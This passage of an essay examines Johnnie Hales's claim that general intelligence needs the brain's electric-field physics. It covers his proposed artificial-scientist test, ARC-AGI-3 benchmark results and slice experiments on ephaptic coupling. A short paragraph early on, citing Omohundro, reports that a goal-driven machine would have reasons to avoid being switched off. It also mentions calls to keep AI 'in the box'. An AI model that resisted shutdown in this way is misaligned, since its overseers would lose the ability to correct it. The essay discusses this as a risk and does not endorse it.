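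The following July, a month before Hales's talk, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, lectured at the University of Sydney. The philosopher Huw Price later recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013) that Tallinn rated his chance of dying in an AI accident as high as that of dying from cancer or heart disease. The lecture notice, *Jaan Tallinn (Skype co-founder) on Catastrophic Risk, Sydney Ideas, 17 July* (Price, 2012), compares an intelligence explosion to a sudden global ecological catastrophe. Tallinn thought researchers could avoid such a catastrophe either by proving that the explosion would go well for humanity or by keeping AIs to narrow domains. He thought the second more practical, and wanted a safety protocol to keep developers from producing an AGI by accident. *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (CSER, 2012), from the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded, appeared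 two weeks before the summit and asked whether people should treat AI like a suspicious package.

Hales doesn't discuss these worries in his article, so the consequences given here are inferred from his view. If he is right, Tallinn's accident can't happen to someone who is only writing programs, and faster computers don't bring the danger closer. A safety protocol would have to cover the few laboratories that build brain physics into chips. An intelligence explosion would probably be slower too, because someone has to manufacture each new chip, whereas software can copy itself almost for free. What one chip has learned may also be hard to move to another.

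Omohundro's warning would still apply if Hales were right, because it concerns systems with goals, whatever they are made of. A machine of Hales's kind that had goals would have the same reasons to avoid being switched off. It might be harder to make safe, because Omohundro's guarantees have to be proved about a program, and it wouldn't have one. A computer program could also do serious harm without being an AGI by Hales's standard.

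Hales came closest to the subject when Hunt asked about the ethics of making machines that might feel pain. He said people would have to build them to find out, and so would "cross the line to see whether you should have crossed the line". He compared this with the atomic bomb and said his own project was "at least controllable", but did not explain how.

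## What the evidence says: original discovery by computers and the brain's electric fields

Hales needed a better argument than the painted flames, and he looked for one in the work of scientists. Scientists discover things nobody knew before. A program that can't do that isn't a modeller of the unknown, so it isn't an AGI in Hales's sense. In *On the status of computationalism as a law of nature* (2011), Hales imagines an artificial scientist, a robot controlled by a program, and asks whether it could do original science as humans do.

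In the abstract, Hales describes three scenarios and concludes that computationalism is false. He had defended the main steps of the argument on the Everything List in August 2009. A 30-page refutation of computationalism, apparently an early version of this paper, was then in peer review.

On the list, Hales defined COMP more broadly than usual, as the claim that a detailed enough computed description of any natural thing, given a suitable body, is equivalent to the thing itself. By that definition, a computed fire would be a fire. Bruno Marchal, another member of the list, told him that this was not computationalism, and Chalmers doesn't believe it about fires. But Hales's counterexample is a human scientist, so if he could show that a computed scientist must differ from a human one, he would also have a case against the narrower claim about minds.

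### Does a simulated scientist have to know everything?

Hales begins by arguing that people could simulate a scientist only if they already knew everything, which would make the simulation pointless. He had explained the idea more fully in *An Empirical Framework for Objective Testing for P-Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2009). Around 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann is supposed to have told a heckler that he could build a machine to do any task that someone described precisely. Hales replies that nobody can precisely describe an original discovery before someone makes it, and that a machine whose builders supplied the discovery would be "an actor with a script".

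But builders can supply a method of learning and leave the program to discover things they don't know. Hales objects that such a program can form new models only in the ways its built-in method allows. This is true, but the way a brain works also limits the new ideas it can form, and Hales doesn't count that against brains.

Hales's another reason for treating brains differently comes from the physics of the senses. The retina responds the same way to a photon that crossed the room as to one that crossed the galaxy. More generally, infinitely many arrangements of the outside world would produce the same signals at a robot's sensors. Hales argues that a program has only these ambiguous signals, so it can't work out what caused them. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats chance on average across all possible problems. He thinks human scientists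 escape these limits because the brain turns its signals into a conscious scene of objects out in the world, which guides their learning as a teacher would.

But the brain makes this scene out of the same ambiguous signals. It may resolve the ambiguity with assumptions that evolution built in, or by moving around and looking again, but a robot could do either. The theorem applies to brains as much as to programs, and both need to solve only the problems that arise in this world, not all possible ones. Hales writes that the brain resolves the ambiguity "by as yet undescribed processes" and takes the success of science as proof that it does. By that standard, a program that succeeded at science would have resolved it too.

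### Doubting computationalism

Hales is most confident about a stranger claim, that an artificial scientist could never propose or debate computationalism as a law of nature. Human scientists can do both, so if the claim is right, humans and programs differ in at least one respect, which Hales thinks is enough to refute their equivalence.

On the list, Hales called a scientist a "correctable liar". People believe contradictory things, propose hypotheses that turn out to be false, and correct some of them. He described humans as informal systems, whose statements are inconsistent and incomplete. A program is a formal system, because it follows fixed rules even when it uses some of them to rewrite others. He concluded that a program can't be wrong in the way a person can, since "it can never know when it is wrong".

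Brent Meeker, another member, saw no contradiction and said Hales had only asserted that informal systems can do things formal ones can't. Hales answered that he had measured it, since the world is full of normal people who hold contradictory beliefs. But a program can also print contradictions while following its rules exactly, so inconsistent statements don't show that no rules produced them. Meeker replied that a formal system could be wrong and use new information to detect the error, and asked whether Hales was allowing humans such information but denying it to the program. He also asked how anyone could tell an informal system from one that nobody had formalised yet.

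A week later Hales put the point differently. He accepted that the program might construct the statements needed for a debate, but said that liars could fake all its evidence, so it could never detect that computationalism was false. In the same message he admitted that a brilliant virtual reality could fool a human just as completely. Quentin Anciaux, also on the list, objected that Hales had assumed his conclusion by calling the brain informal. Marchal agreed with Hales's conclusion but found this reasoning "not convincing at all". They were right, at least about the version Hales gave them, because it assumed the difference between people and programs that he needed to demonstrate.

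### A robot in two rooms

In the remaining scenario, the artificial scientist studies itself and humans, looking for the law of nature that produces scientists like itself. Hales returns to the liars, whom he says it could not handle. But he concedes that if a computer-based scientist passed a test of scientific behaviour, its success would support computationalism. He calls such a test "quite practical" and says people could apply it to a machine of any design.

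He says computationalism is false "with certainty in one very specific, critical place", but if that were certain, nobody would need to run the test. The argument for certainty fails, so the test is the most valuable part of the paper.

Hales had worked out a version of it in 2009. He gives a robot something like hunger, so that it must "do science or die". The robot enters a room containing a hidden energy supply that it doesn't know how to open. It explores, uses up power and fails. It then moves to another room, where objects repeatedly arrange themselves in a pattern based on the knight's move in chess (one step, a right turn, two steps). Each time they do, the robot gets a little energy. When it returns to the first room, it can open the main supply only by making the same pattern out of completely different objects.

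The pattern stands in for a law of nature. The robot has to notice it, work out that it matters and apply it somewhere new. Neither the robot's builders nor the testers can know the rooms in advance. Humans in suits that restrict them to the robot's abilities would serve as controls, and their results would set the time limits. A robot run by an ordinary program could serve as the placebo. Hales concedes that these are "very basic intelligence tests". He counts a pass as evidence that the machine is conscious. He writes that a failure would refute the machine's design but would not show that the machine lacks consciousness. When he announced the paper in *A scientifically sound, objective test for consciousness* (2009), he said the test would be possible, but neither easy nor cheap.

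### Programs and the unknown in 2026

Nobody is known to have built Hales's rooms, but a test that resembles them appeared in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that give an AI system no rules or stated goal. The system has to explore to learn what its actions do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the challenge as adapting on the fly to new interactive environments.

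OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved famous open problems in mathematics, but it did badly at first on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. On one of the benchmark's games, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed much of its model's poor performance to memory. When it let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense it along the way, the model solved all six levels of that game.

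Later models did much better:

| Model | Setup | Score on ARC-AGI-3 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | standard, with notes the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* |
| GPT-6 Astra | special adapter for the provider | 99.9% | a news report in EconoTimes (2026) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | special adapter for the provider | 100% | Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026* |

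In 2019 Hales told Cook that AI systems broke down when they encountered something new, and he used this to argue that computed models never match the brain's function. The complaint was fair then, but it is no longer true in general. The jump in GPT-5.6 Sol's scores is especially awkward for him because it came from better use of the model's memory and required no new physics.

Hales could still say that these games are easier than his rooms. A computer game supplies clean digital information, with little of the sensory ambiguity that he thinks defeats programs. The model has no body and no hunger. Its developers also knew what kind of test it would face, though not every puzzle. It had learned from a vast amount of human writing, whereas Hales wanted a machine that learns how to learn, with no earlier training in any particular field. But he predicted that a machine dependent on such training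 would fail in a new environment, and that prediction was wrong for these games. His human controls would also have had decades of schooling.

The clearest case of a program discovering something nobody knew comes from mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s, and OpenAI published the proof. Its developers did not know the proof, so they could not have scripted it, which refutes Hales's claim that a simulated scientist must already know everything.

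But Hales asks for laws of the natural world, and a proof needs no observation of nature. Protein design comes closer because experiments test the results. Researchers have used AI to design new proteins, made them in the laboratory and found that some bound their intended targets. Many designs fail, as one would expect in real research. Hales proposed in 2009 that a test subject could prove its discovery by inventing a technology that depends on it. A protein that binds is a technology, but designing one doesn't require a new law of nature, since biologists already know a great deal about binding.

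None of these results meets all of Hales's conditions at once. A robot would meet them if it discovered an unfamiliar physical regularity through its own sensors and then used it somewhere else. It is hard to see why brain physics should be what is missing when the parts people have tried separately keep working without it. Hales is not known to have replied publicly to the 2026 results.

### Ability without experience

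Hales designed his test to detect consciousness. He argues that scientists depend on conscious observation, so anything that does real science must have some visual experience. If a computer program passed, he would have to accept that it was conscious or give up his claim that science requires experience.

A common objection to the link is that people can imagine a machine that behaves like a scientist but feels nothing. Hales answers that physicists know the neutrino only through its effects, and nobody may dismiss it just by imagining those effects without it. This is a good reply to an argument from imagination alone, but physicists also had to rule out other causes of what they measured. Hales also points to hallucination and dreamless sleep, in which people lose the ability to do science along with normal experience of the world. That shows how humans do science, but a program may do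 it another way, as Mahoney's balloon flies without wings.

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, distinguishes intelligence, which he sees as mainly about doing things, from consciousness, which he sees as about being, in the sense that there is something it is like to be the system. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means, and allows that present AI is arguably intelligent in some ways. He doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, and suspects that only living things have it.

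Seth agrees with Hales that a simulation is usually not the real thing, but he makes an exception for things that are themselves computations, which Hales leaves out. He also criticises Chalmers's thought experiment about swapping neurons for chips. Some neurons apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, so Seth thinks a perfect silicon replacement would need a silicon metabolism, which he considers impossible.

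That also counts against Hales's chip, which has no metabolism. Seth mentions electromagnetic fields as one of several things in the brain that might matter for consciousness, along with the flow of chemical messengers, but he gives them no special importance. He admits that he has no conclusive argument and that his is a minority view, but it is consistent with every AI result of 2026. Discovery by a program counts against Hales's claim about AGI but doesn't settle whether the program has experiences.

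### What electric fields do to neurons

Hales's positive proposal depends on whether the brain's electric fields do anything. Experiments on slices of living brain tissue have given good reason to think they do, although neuroscientists long thought of them mostly as a by-product.

In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons* (2011), Anastassiou and colleagues used twelve electrodes to stimulate and record from neurons in slices of rat cortex. The fields they applied changed the voltage across a neuron's membrane by less than half a millivolt, whereas a resting neuron usually needs a rise of more than ten millivolts to fire. Yet these small changes strongly affected the timing of impulses in neurons that were already firing, especially when the field varied slowly, at fewer than eight cycles a second.

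In *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity*, Fröhlich and McCormick (2010) tested whether a network's activity and its electric field could influence each other. They recorded slow rhythms in slices of ferret cortex and applied fields that varied with the activity from moment to moment. Fields that reinforced the natural one made the rhythm more regular, and fields that opposed it made the rhythm less regular.

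Chiang and colleagues (2019), in *The Journal of Physiology*, studied slow waves of activity in slices of mouse hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The waves travelled at about a tenth of a metre per second and kept going after the researchers blocked the synapses and the direct electrical junctions between cells. The waves even crossed a complete cut in the tissue when the two pieces lay close together. Applying an electric field against the wave could stop it. This is strong evidence that electric fields can carry activity from one group of neurons to another.

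So Hales was right to complain that neuroscientists neglected the brain's electric field, but these experiments don't show that intelligence needs it. They concern rhythms and the timing of impulses in brain slices, which don't learn skills or solve problems. To show that intelligence needs the field, researchers would have to interfere with it in a working brain without affecting the synapses, and find that thinking suffered.

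Even that would not settle the argument with the computationalists, because a program can simulate fields too. Chiang and colleagues also built a computer model of their slice. In the model, as in the tissue, the field passed the wave along and an opposing field blocked it. Hales is right only if a computed field that is accurate and fast enough still can't do what the brain's physical field does.

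### The comparison nobody has run

In 2019 Hales proposed an experiment that addresses this, with one artificial brain that contains the physics and another that runs a model of it. The experiment doesn't depend on his preference for fields. He invited people who favoured other physics, including quantum effects or engineered living tissue, to build their own candidates and put them through the same learning tasks.

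Ten years earlier, he had suggested a neater version in which the designers include a control that switches the supposedly essential physics on and off in a single machine, then see whether its ability to pass the test changes as they predict. Using one machine rules out most of the other reasons two machines might learn at different speeds, such as the number of parts or the quality of the wiring. A drop in performance with the physics switched off would show that this machine uses its field. To show that no program could replace the field, the experimenters would then have to feed a computed version of its effects back into the circuits and find that the machine still failed.

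Nobody is known to have run either comparison. The neuromorphic chips and ordinary computers needed for the model side have been available for years. The other side needs the chip that Hales was still building in 2022, and he has published no learning results from it.
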